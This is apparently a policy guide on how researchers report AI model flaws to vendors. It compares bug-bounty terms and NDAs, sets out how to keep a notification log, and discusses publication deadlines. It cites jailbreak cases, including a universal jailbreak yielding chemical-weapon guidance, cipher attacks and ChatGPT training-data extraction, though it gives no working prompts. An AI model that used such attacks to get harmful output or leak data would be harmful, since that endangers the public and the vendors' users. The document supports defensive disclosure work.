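Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. In their view, Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks after the government's action against Fable 5, and had no such incentive for biological ones. The timing supports them, but the public bounty already had similar terms in May, a month before the government acted, including the freedom to report similar flaws elsewhere. Pressure may well explain why Anthropic extended those terms to cyber jailbreaks, but not where the terms came from.

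The subject matter also gives some reason for different rules. Vendors can patch a software flaw, but a leaked answer about a pathogen could remain dangerous after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. This justifies keeping the answers, and perhaps the test questions, secret permanently. It is a much weaker reason to forbid researchers from saying, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix.

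Strict NDAs may also deter the people these programmes need. When OpenAI launched its original bounty, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security called its non-disclosure rule "shortsighted", as the journalist Alexander Culafi reported. She said the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs for pay that isn't guaranteed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints in an online discussion of the GPT-5.5 biological bounty, including one from someone who was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many capable researchers stay away, and neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants who refused to sign.

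A group that wants to publish should settle the publication terms before applying to a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invites applications to its bounty and, separately, reports of biological jailbreaks that somebody else has already posted publicly.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon and open-weight developers

According to Piao and colleagues, Google has a dedicated channel for abuse risks, its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, and assesses both the impact and the probability of a finding. It accepts reports of model extraction because a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive intellectual property. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws and changed its AI-related rules more often than any other vendor in their study, mostly to refine how it evaluates and pays for reports. Meta lists factors that reduce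 a payout and excludes results that researchers can't reproduce consistently, so the success rate is especially important in a report to Meta.

Amazon includes AI flaws in its ordinary policy. It treats problems such as hallucinations as questions "about responsible AI usage" with no clear effect on an application's security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has a security bounty but directs reports of problems with its models to a safety email address.

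Some of these companies also release open-weight models. A finding about such a model may concern copies that thousands of other people run, but a vendor's bounty typically lists its own products and services, so the group should ask whether the policy also covers the released weights. Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers, is worth contacting too because it encourages AI reports and doesn't treat its list of categories as exhaustive. For models from Mistral or DeepSeek, the group can repeat the searches by Piao and colleagues and save any policy it finds, or record the search date if it finds none.

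The descriptions from Piao and colleagues go up to August 2025, and those from Barton-Cooper and Gleave date from August 2026. A group should confirm each term marked "check" in the vendor's current policy before relying on it.

| Programme and date of terms | Security bugs | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks | Reply promised | Safe harbour | NDA | Publication and other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
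| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty, November 2025 | Yes | Only with a verifiable security impact | No; separate form | Prompt; aim of 3 business days in the CVE policy | Yes, including research on model issues | None stated | After OpenAI authorises it, with an aim of 90 days; no exception for other vendors |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Sent to the security bounty | Yes, if reproducible at least 50% of the time | No | As for the security bounty | As for the security bounty | None stated | As for the security bounty |
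| OpenAI, Bio Bounty, July 2026 | No | No | Universal biological ones only | None stated | None stated | Yes | NDA in the earlier round covered all findings and communications |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty, May 2026 | Yes | Not named | Unpaid, by email | 3 business days | Yes; unclear for jailbreaks | None stated | After written confirmation; free to report similar flaws to other vendors |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | No | No | Universal biological ones only | None stated | None stated | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix; no exception for other vendors |
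| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme, July 2026 | No | No | Cyber ones in Fable 5 | Check | Check | No, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Both allowed, with publication at an agreed time, according to the same source |
| Google, from Piao and colleagues and Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Yes | Check | No; feedback tools in the product | None for the feedback tools | Check | Check | Check |
| Microsoft, from Piao and colleagues | Yes | Check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Check |
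| Meta, from Piao and colleagues and Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Yes | Check | No | Check | Check | Check | Check |
| xAI, from Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Yes | Check | No; safety email address | Check | Check | Check | Check |
| Amazon and Nvidia, from Piao and colleagues | Yes | Check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Check |

### Whether jailbreaks belong in disclosure programmes

Google says it rejects jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao and colleagues). According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has also argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to receive reports through tools in the product. OpenAI similarly excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because they aren't discrete bugs that engineers can fix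 directly.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is persuasive when a chatbot produces something rude, but it fails when the output would help the user harm other people, for example with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of biological jailbreaks, so they evidently regard some harm outside the session as their responsibility.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that a fix must take long, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Google's statement that complete mitigation may be infeasible could still be true, because researchers may find another class the next day. But a vendor that can block an attack quickly has good reason to want the report, even if other attacks will follow. Software companies fix individual flaws for the same reason, though they expect to find more.

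OpenAI's argument is stronger against a general bounty than against a reporting channel. A company that paid for every jailbreak would have to decide which of many slight variations deserved money and how harmful each answer was. OpenAI's biological programme avoids much of this by setting five questions and defining success in advance. A company can therefore run a workable bounty for a narrow kind of jailbreak. For everything else, it can accept reports without paying, as long as researchers can describe the method, receive an acknowledgement and learn what happened.

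Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools and found that they met none of those conditions. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't track the report. To report unlawful content, a user fills in a separate form explaining why the material is illegal in their country, and Google doesn't guarantee any action. Both tools cover individual responses, so a researcher can't use either to explain a technique that works across hundreds of requests.

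The email address at xAI was no more useful in the one case they describe. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, so even with a report this serious he couldn't know whether anybody had read it. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, and one case doesn't show how it handles other reports.

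Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose their interest in better reporting channels. Both work on AI safety research, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They report that even with FAR.AI's contacts, the experience of reporting attacks is uneven. Developers listen, but they dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Other researchers lack these contacts and depend on the published channels.

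The mismatch between reports and harm also extends beyond a few companies. Content safety problems, such as discrimination, toxic output and misinformation, made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, yet only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident data come largely from the press and probably overrepresent misinformation, which is easy to notice. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content safety problems through dedicated reporting systems and let outside researchers study the data, though they don't conclude that bounties should cover all of these problems.

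### How far the policies support the criticism

The companies' own pages confirm Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most serious complaint, which is about the NDAs. Anthropic's programme page includes a ban on disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 page includes an NDA clause covering all findings and communications. Neither page makes an exception for governments or other vendors. Anthropic also confirms that it grades submissions with an internal rubric at its sole discretion.

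Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages limit their bounties to biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This makes the gap worse than their essay suggests, because a researcher who gets a model to give instructions for a chemical weapon can't enter either bounty. They also argue that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to disclose such a jailbreak to developers, but Anthropic's May policy invited anyone to email jailbreaks, without mentioning an NDA, and OpenAI had an online form. These routes may not be safe or effective, since neither policy promises a researcher who uses them a decision or a repair date.

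Their concern that safe harbour may not cover jailbreak research applies to Anthropic's wording but not to OpenAI's, at least as of November 2025. They also ask for bounties that run all year rather than for a month or two at a time. Anthropic's biological programme was already ongoing in March 2026, and OpenAI's became ongoing in July, shortly before the essay appeared, but both still select their participants.

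Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose expert panel rates AI companies' safety practices. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Risk assessment seems too broad a category to settle the dispute about disclosure, because Google DeepMind earned the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks.

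Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Vendors would publish their grading rubrics, and an independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent clearinghouse to pass reports to every affected developer. Vendors could change their NDAs and publish their rubrics without waiting for the clearinghouse. Anthropic's cyber programme, if its terms are as they describe, already allows more publication than their proposed NDA would.

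## Notifying vendors and keeping the log

A vendor's terms can restrict what a research group may tell other vendors, so the group should work out whom it needs to notify before it submits anything. It then reads the terms of each channel, sends a short first notice if the channel is insecure, and follows with the full report and a proposed publication date. It logs every message, reply, promise and failure to reply, and tests again when a vendor says it has fixed the problem.

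### Whom to notify

The notification list begins with the developers of the models on which the attack worked. It should also include companies that build applications on those models, cloud services that resell them and, for open-weight models, the sites that host the files. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, an application maker can limit what its assistant reads and sends, and a host can put a warning on the download page.

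In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, warns that someone who spots a problem in one system may not be "looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". A group can check other models by repeating its test on them, where their terms allow it. Application makers are harder to find, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists unknown downstream vendors as a separate problem. The model's developer knows its business customers, so the group can ask it to forward a notice. The log should record whether the developer agreed, because the group usually can't check that the notice arrived.

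Application makers mostly need a defence, so the group can send them a description of the danger and a tested defence without the working attack prompts.

The group's list of vendors should include every affected party, with either the date of the notice or the reason for not sending one. It is easy to miss a party when the list is long. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names eight affected services, including Microsoft's Copilot, but its vendor table has seven entries and omits Microsoft. Somebody may have told Microsoft by another route, but a reader can't tell.

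### Reading the terms

A group should read a programme's terms before using its form, because submitting a report may count as accepting them. The main risk is an NDA that also bars the group from warning other companies, which the NDAs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties may do. A group that signs such an NDA and then finds the same weakness in a competitor's model may have to either break the contract or leave the competitor's users exposed.

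The group can avoid this by using an unpaid channel that has no NDA, or by asking for a written exception before it signs. The security company VulnCheck won't take part in any programme that prohibits public disclosure, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A university group that has to publish could reasonably adopt this stricter rule, though it would give up some rewards and possibly a promise of safe harbour.

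According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the July 2026 guide from CISA and its partners asks vendors to drop NDA terms that would stop a researcher from ever disclosing. Groups can cite this official guide when they ask for an exception, but it doesn't bind vendors. The log should include the request and any written refusal. For each channel, the group should also save a copy of the terms and record who read them, what they forbid and why the group accepted or declined them.

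### The notice

Some channels are unsuitable for sending a working attack. Many people may read a general support inbox, and an employee's personal account may be poorly protected. The July guide advises vendors to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support because mixing the two can lead to "overlooked and undervalued reports or accidental disclosure", as quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

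The first notice through such a channel should name the product, describe the consequence in one sentence, say how urgent it is, and ask for a secure contact by a given date. It shouldn't contain prompts, code or harmful outputs. Even a secure form may have an exposed field, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* warns reporters not to put sensitive information in the product name because the system copies it into an acknowledgement email.

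The full report follows once the group has a suitable contact. It should contain the following.

| Content | Reason |
|---|---|
| The consequence, in the opening sentence | Helps staff send the report to the right team |
| Product, model, version, means of access, settings and place of testing | Developers need these to find the fault, and the law may differ by place |
| Dates, attempts and successes | Tells the engineer how many attempts to make |
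| Steps to reproduce the attack, with the smallest demonstration that works | Lets the vendor confirm the finding without receiving more harmful material than it needs |
| Severity rating, with reasons | Gives the vendor something specific to accept or dispute |
| Any defence the group has tested | May shorten the repair |
| Other parties notified, or just their number if names would expose them | Lets vendors coordinate their fixes |
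| Anything already public, and any sign of criminal use | Changes how quickly the vendor has to act |
| Proposed publication date and planned contents | Lets the vendor object while there is still time |
| A contact, the credit the group wants, and a date for the reply | Makes a missed reply easy to identify |

Researchers might leave their publication plans out of a report because few forms have a field for them. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that knowing these plans was critical for setting priorities, but only CERT/CC and Google collected them among the 12 reporting systems surveyed. On other forms, a group can put its plans in the free-text field.

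The proposed publication date should be specific, because a vendor can't plan around "soon", and it should be open to discussion. A researcher could write, "We plan to publish on 1 March and would like to hear by 1 February if you need longer."

### Keeping the log

Each log entry needs the date, the sender, the recipient, the route, a short summary and a link to the stored message. If the message contains a promise, the entry should also have the due date and the name of the group member who will check it. The group should log "We'll look into it" as an acknowledgement, not as a promise to repair anything. After a phone call, a member can write a note the same day and send it to the vendor to confirm. The group should also save copies of messages on a vendor's portal, since it may lose access to them when the vendor closes the case.

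Quoting the vendor's words is safer than reducing them to a status. In the 2025 CERT/CC case, DeepSeek replied 21 days after the notice, classing the finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability and promising to continue improving its protection. The vendor table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, which a reader could easily take to mean that the attack had failed. In the full statement, printed underneath, DeepSeek appears to accept that it was a jailbreak but dispute what kind of flaw it was.

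### One finding and three companies

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, September 2026) gives an unusually clear account of how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded differently to a report of the same jailbreak. The log below is based on that account.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Report or event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, day not given | Anthropic | Report to the user-safety email address | No meaningful feedback |
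| 20 May | Anthropic | Second report to the same address | No meaningful feedback |
| Not given | Anthropic | Messages to individual safety researchers at the company, then a detailed report to the one who answered | The researcher gave an assurance that the report would reach the relevant teams |
| 20 May | OpenAI | Report through the content form, followed by a transcript and explanations | Replies within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams |
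| 20 May | Google | Two reports, with details and screenshots, through Gemini's in-product tool | No reply |
| 5 June | Google | Harmful answers from a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had become shorter and less detailed | No explanation |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Fable 5, with a restriction like one the report had recommended | No confirmation that the report had influenced it |

OpenAI clearly responded best in this case. But each company received the report by a different route, so we can't tell how much the responses reflect the company's attitude and how much they reflect the quality of the channel. Someone who used Google's security form instead of the product's feedback tool might have received an answer, even if only a rejection. The account also comes from one researcher, and the companies may remember the events differently.

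Anthropic's response is harder to classify. The company's public policy in May asked people to email jailbreak reports, but two emails produced nothing useful. The report got through because one employee answered a stranger's message. That employee's assurance is worth logging as a personal promise, separate from any acknowledgement by the company. A group with fewer leads or less persistence might well have had no response to log.

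The last two rows show why a group should keep testing even if nobody replies. Google's model changed within 16 days of the report, but the company may have updated it for another reason. Rivasseau would "like to believe" that the report played a role in Anthropic's decision, which is an appropriately modest claim. The group should log the change and its date, note that the cause is unknown, and include any answer the vendor gives when asked.

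The missing dates also matter to an outsider judging whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The first email to the company went out on an unspecified day in April, so Anthropic had between 20 and 49 days before the second email.

*Talking Trojan: Analyzing an Industry-Wide Disclosure* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) studies one software security disclosure to many vendors. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), a paper on how to reach large numbers of affected parties, cites it. Researchers can write such an analysis only if they have kept the correspondence, so a good log may also help people study disclosure long after the flaw is gone.

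### Testing a claimed fix

When a vendor announces a fix, the group should repeat the original test with the same settings and at least as many attempts. If the attack fails in all ten of ten attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate still reaches about 28%. If it fails in all forty of forty, the interval reaches about 9%. The group should also try a few reworded versions and count them separately, since the vendor may have blocked only the exact text in the report.

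Applications built on a model may keep using the older version for some time after the developer repairs it, so the group needs to test through the application as well as through the developer's own service. Before testing, the group should check that the vendor's permission to test still applies after the case closes.

The log entry for a retest gives the version, date, and number of attempts and successes, next to the vendor's description of the fix. If the attack still works sometimes, the group sends the vendor the new counts and asks whether it plans further work. Retesting is especially important when a group has made a release conditional on the fix. Rivasseau, for example, will publish the code only when it is useless and mitigations are in place, and the researcher can't know that without testing again.

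### No channel

If a vendor has no reporting channel, the group can look for a security.txt file, then try the general contact address, then employees who have published on AI security. The group sends each of these contacts the first notice, which leaves out the exploit. The log should list every address tried, where the group found it and whether the message bounced.

Trying different routes matters more than repeating one. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian found CISA's own access keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA's disclosure platform was meant for flaws affecting other organisations. Help Net Security reports that CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it. CISA later admitted that its channels "were not well defined". Going to a journalist worked, but it also revealed an open security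 hole to another outsider, so a group should normally contact a coordinator first.

Some researchers go to a regulator when they expect a hostile reception from the vendor. *Snitches Get Stitches*, a 2020 paper on whistleblowing, describes researchers who made it a practice to report payment-system flaws to banking regulators instead of banks, after their reports to companies outside the technology industry had led to legal threats. They argue that this removes the legal threat and pushes the industry to make repairs. It is less clear which regulator could do the same for a chatbot. Officials may also respond more drastically than the researchers intended, as they did with Fable 5, so the log should state what the researchers asked them to do.

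### "Out of scope"

A reply of "out of scope" may mean that the bounty won't pay, that another team handles the problem, or that the company doesn't intend to fix it. The group should ask which is meant, and whether the programme's confidentiality rules still apply to a report it has rejected. Otherwise, the group could stay silent while waiting for a fix that nobody is working on.

If another team handles such reports, the group sends the report there and logs the transfer. If the vendor says it won't fix the flaw, the embargo no longer gives that vendor time for a repair, and under VulnCheck's policy the coordinated timeline may no longer apply. But other vendors may still be working on fixes, and the group has to consider their users before it publishes. The log entry should quote the refusal, name the person who sent it, and state how the group interpreted it.

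### Disputes over severity

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a finding that one developer puts in its highest category "might barely raise an eyebrow" with another. When a vendor rates a finding lower than the group did, the next step depends on why they differ. If they disagree about whether the attack works, they can settle it with a joint test, agreeing on the number of attempts beforehand. If they disagree about how many customers are exposed, the answer depends on the vendor's data, so the group can ask for a figure or at least a range.

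A dispute about what counts as serious harm may never end. An independent expert can help, but the group shouldn't delay notices to anyone else because of the dispute. The group logs both ratings and the evidence that would settle the dispute. The vendor can also write a short statement to be published with the finding, as DeepSeek did.

### Silence

The July guide advises vendors to acknowledge a report, ideally within two or three business days. Mindgard, an AI security company, asks for an acknowledgement within seven days in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It may turn to a coordinator if it tries to contact the vendor at least three times, by several methods over 30 days or more, and gets no reply.

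Waiting 30 days for a first reply is reasonable for a minor flaw, but it is a long time for a serious one that attackers could easily find. In that case, the group would do better to contact a coordinator after one week without a reply. It can keep trying the vendor in the meantime.

If a vendor doesn't reply by the due date, the group should log that the same day, along with the contact route it used and the next one it will try. The group is still bound by any terms it has already accepted. If those terms require consent to publish, the group needs legal advice before it treats the lack of a reply as permission.

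### One vendor fixes it first

One vendor's early fix can expose the customers of slower vendors. VulnCheck treats any published patch as a public disclosure, which makes sense for downloadable software because attackers can compare the old and new versions. A change to a hosted model reveals less, but attackers could still learn from a detailed release note what to try against other vendors' models.

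The group should ask the faster vendor to keep its announcement general while the others work on their fixes. With that vendor's consent, the group can also tell the slower ones which defence worked. A slow vendor that knows a competitor has solved the problem will find it harder to argue that no solution exists. If it still won't give a repair date, the group has to decide how much longer the other vendors' customers should wait for a public warning. The log needs a separate repair date and test result for each vendor, and should record who learned of the early fix and when.

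### What coordinators can do today

CERT/CC is the most useful coordinator for most groups because it already handles AI flaws and accepts reports about any vendor. It can review a finding, contact the vendors, assign a CVE number and publish a notice. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* promises a response within three days. A reporter needs an account on its VINCE platform to talk to the vendors and follow the case, but can create one after submitting the report. Reporters may use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC passes their contact details to vendors unless they object.

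CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the severity is low or its staff lack time. A group should therefore log both the date it submits the report and the date CERT/CC accepts the case, and keep notifying vendors itself until CERT/CC accepts. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists, although the date can move. The group should agree to this schedule before it hands over the case.

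CERT/CC can't make vendors answer. In the 2025 jailbreak case it notified five vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, giving the vendors between 17 and 50 days. The notice's table contains a statement from DeepSeek and records that none had been received from the other six. According to the notice's summary, however, "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services. Perhaps some vendors replied informally, but the table doesn't support the summary. Even so, CERT/CC publicly recorded which vendors had not provided statements, which is more than most researchers could do alone.

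CISA now runs a separate platform, VINCE-NT. After 17 November 2026, anyone who expects CISA to act on a report must submit it there. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) quotes the agency as saying the platform is for vulnerabilities that "may receive a CVE ID". A prompt injection that leaks data probably fits that description better than a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it.

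FLARE-AI, the common reporting system launched in July 2026, can already suggest recipients for a report, and the group then sends the report itself. Longpre and colleagues designed the system to deliver one report to dozens of organisations, but at launch Zhu and colleagues could deliver reports only to the few that had agreed to receive them. One of its connections is to CERT/CC, through VINCE. A group that uses FLARE-AI should log each confirmed delivery, because selecting a company's name in the demonstration doesn't mean the company has received the report.

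In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send standard flaw reports to every affected party in the supply chain. It remains a proposal, and FLARE-AI is the nearest working version. FLARE-AI can pass on a report, but it doesn't have staff, as a centre would, to follow up when a vendor ignores it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, not yet open for submissions, that would verify submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the AI companies, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed.

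The clearinghouse would address the main weaknesses of the current system, but it would need careful design. Companies that fund the bounties might expect some influence over the grades. Identity checks could deter researchers who now use pseudonyms with CERT/CC. A central store of unpatched jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. Publishing the grading standard and keeping working prompts separate from case files would reduce some of these risks.

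Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement, which suggests that this isn't public, so outsiders can't currently assume that a report to one member will reach the rest. A researcher can ask a member to pass the finding on, and then log its answer, but should still notify the others directly.

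The US government's Gold Eagle, which officials also call a clearinghouse, does a different job. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a system that checks the large numbers of vulnerability reports AI tools now help produce and removes duplicates. It can pass qualifying reports into CISA's coordination process, but nothing in the article suggests that it would grade a jailbreak or negotiate with the company whose model is affected.

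## Setting the publication date and recording the reason

A publication deadline gives a vendor time to repair a flaw and stops it from postponing the repair indefinitely. The deadline has to be late enough that a competent vendor can meet it and firm enough that a reluctant one takes it seriously. Most customary deadlines come from teams that find bugs in ordinary software, and only some of the reasons for them apply to attacks on models.

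### How 90 days became the convention

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Before setting it, the team's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. They recall in their disclosure FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025) that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then began telling each vendor in its first message that the report would become public after 90 days.

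Since February 2015, vendors have also been able to ask for 14 more days. Of the 1,927 flaws counted in the FAQ since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. Most vendors can therefore meet a deadline of about three months, but the figures don't show how many would have done so without one. In a before-and-after comparison, one vendor's response time for the same product improved by 40% over seven years, which is some evidence that the deadline helped. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix its bugs ahead of other people's, so a small university group shouldn't expect the same speed.

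The team has changed the rule several times. In 2020 it published on day 90 even if the fix came earlier, hoping that vendors would release fixes sooner to give users time to install them. According to ZDNet's *Google Project Zero testing 30-day grace period on bug details*, the team saw no significant change in how fast vendors worked. In 2021 it adopted the "90+30" rule and published the details 30 days after a timely fix. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a bug fixed on day 47 and published on day 77.

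### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026 that it was ending both the extra 30 days and the 14-day extension. It now publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists. The 90-day period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

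This is close to the rule the team tried in 2020, but the team now assumes that attackers can work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month protects hardly anyone. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives two further reasons. Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. They have also helped Project Zero find more flaws, from a few a year in some products to several a week, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

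Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs, push them to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more severe ones, and lead some vendors to stop trying. The staged schedule gives them more than a year to prepare for the 30-day deadline.

Three days later, Anthropic announced its own change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90 for all. If a vendor doesn't respond, Anthropic aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

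Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the vendor asks for one and is making progress. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers already exploit, with a possible extension of seven more. Anthropic also agrees to longer schedules for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

The two teams disagree about whether severity should affect the publication date. Project Zero ignores it because a flaw's severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers find it. This is a good argument. Severity increases both the harm from waiting, during which an attacker may find the flaw, and the harm from publishing before a fix. If it multiplies both by the same factor, the best date doesn't change. Anthropic's distinction makes more sense as a way to set priorities, because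 a vendor's engineers can't fix everything at once and an earlier deadline helps them decide which flaws to fix first.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline. The company normally publishes a flaw only with the vendor's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of exploitation, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted "with appropriate diligence", if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people or property. This lets OpenAI choose a date that suits the repair, but the vendor doesn't know how long it has, and outsiders have no deadline to judge a delay by. A group that adopts this approach has to record more, because it judges each date separately.

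All three policies cover bugs that these companies find in other people's software. None sets a deadline for jailbreaks that researchers report to Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic handles outside reports under a separate policy. A group can still mention the 30 days when it negotiates a publication date. A company that expects volunteers to fix a serious flaw in a month needs a good reason to ask for much longer itself, though retraining a model may be one.

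### The rediscovery argument

The case for shorter deadlines depends largely on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. If the chance of that is a constant 10% per 30 days, it is about 27% over 90 days (1 − 0.9³). If the chance is 30% per 30 days, it rises to about 66%.

Nobody has good figures for the real rate of rediscovery. Anthropic reports more rediscovery as models improve but gives no number. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Total reports have presumably grown too, so the chance of two people finding a particular flaw may have risen much less. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions a paper in which public models rediscovered some of the flaws first attributed to Anthropic's Mythos. This shows that rediscovery is possible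 under controlled conditions, but an attacker may not know which program to examine.

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, told a security mailing list that he was tempted to treat all flaws found with a language model as trivially discoverable and stop embargoing them. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it matters whether somebody found the flaw with a small model on a home computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars. A research group can apply this by recording what its search cost. FAR.AI's cost of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 suggests that attackers will soon find similar ones, while an attack that took months of specialist work may stay private for longer.

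Dahlman also argued that language models speed up the reporting of flaws more than the repair. The evidence on repair is mixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. But Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that volunteer projects took under 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31 (quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). Many of Anthropic's reports may be recent, and thousands of reports are harder to handle than a few carefully chosen ones. For a group with a single finding, Silvanovich's experience is probably the better guide to what maintainers can do.

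### Which reasons apply to models

Rediscovery applies to models as well as software, because attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. The argument about patches is weaker for a hosted model, which has no public patch to study. The problem of volume doesn't affect a group that makes one or two findings a year.

Project Zero has had difficulty deciding whether a bug counts as fixed. This is, if anything, harder for models, because an update often only lowers an attack's success rate. With a fixed publication date, the group can publish without first agreeing with the vendor on whether the attack has been fixed.

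The most important difference between software bugs and attacks on AI systems is how much publication can help attackers if the fix is late. Google Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed bugs hardly helps attackers in the short term, because each report usually covers only one part of a working attack and building the rest takes considerable skill. It also notes that attackers prefer published flaws that need little extra work. A jailbreak prompt may need no extra work at all. A fixed publication date is therefore reasonable for the warning and the paper, but not necessarily for working prompts and code.

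Project Zero's response to a refusal also needs adapting for AI systems. If a vendor declines to fix a bug, the team publishes the technical details and treats it as an ordinary bug. An AI vendor may decline a jailbreak report only because its programme excludes jailbreaks. That is a good reason to stop waiting for the vendor, but it does little to justify publishing the prompts, because the output may still be harmful.

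### A 90-day wait in 2023

Nasr and colleagues' *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) shows how a 90-day wait worked for a flaw in a model. The team recovered more than ten thousand examples of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. According to Language Log's *Extracting training data from LLMs*, the paper appeared on 28 November, day 90. The attack didn't work on any other production model they tested, so they were waiting for only one developer.

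OpenAI worked with the researchers on a mitigation. When 404 Media tried the attack after publication, ChatGPT refused (*Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*). But a reporter for The Decoder could still get results from a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). According to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*, the researchers pointed out that OpenAI had blocked the exploit without removing the underlying weakness, which was that the model still memorised training data.

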